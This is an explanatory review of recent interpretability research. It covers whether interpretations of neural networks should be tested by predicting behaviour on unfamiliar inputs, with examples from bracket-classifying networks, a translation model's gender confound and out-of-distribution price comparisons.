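*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictions under changed conditions should be a standard test of any interpretation. It compares this with Charles Darwin's prediction about an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long. Darwin inferred that a moth with an equally long tongue must exist, and people found such a moth more than four decades later. For neural networks, the paper recommends tests that preserve the proposed mechanism but remove shortcuts that could produce the same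 behaviour.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show why familiar examples aren't enough to test an interpretation. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that makes the model choose a masculine word might detect doctors or men. Both interpretations fit all the data, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor. If the unit detects doctors, the model will wrongly choose the masculine word, which is evidence of bias. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards.

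They rate attention patterns, which show how much weight a network gives to each earlier token, as failing on all three. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used them successfully for prediction. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The string ")(" distinguishes them because only the counting rule accepts it.

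The researchers looked for parts of each network that gave different weight to positions where, up to that point, there were more closing brackets than opening ones. They used only ordinary strings, on which both rules agree. Networks with such a part usually followed the matching rule on the new strings, so the researchers could use a network's internals to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

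Yet the pattern often didn't cause the behaviour it predicted. When the researchers made the networks give equal weight to all earlier positions, some followed the matching rule less often, as expected, but others followed it more often, which means the pattern had been making them follow it less. Li and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can be useful for prediction even if it is wrong about the mechanism. They compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without knowing how the two are connected.

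Biderman and colleagues disagree, although Naomi Saphra is an author of both papers. They consider prediction a necessary sign of understanding but not a sufficient one, because a curve fitted to past results can predict new ones without explaining them. That may not matter to someone who only needs to know when a model will fail, but it matters more if conditions change so that the fitted correlation no longer holds.

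In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the internal causes of a language model's answers to predict whether it would be right on unfamiliar kinds of input. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. They first located the internal values that carry the comparison when prices are in dollars. To predict whether the model would be right about a price in lira, they copied those values from the new case into familiar cases and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Across five tasks, this method raised the average AUC by about 14% compared with earlier methods. However, it requires running the model on the new input, so it can be used to check an answer but doesn't let a person predict one in advance.

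*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that researchers should compare interpretability tools with simple alternatives such as prompting, not only with each other. This comparison changes the conclusion in *Pando*, where the sparse autoencoder ranks third among the six tools on models without explanations but does no better than ten examples alone.
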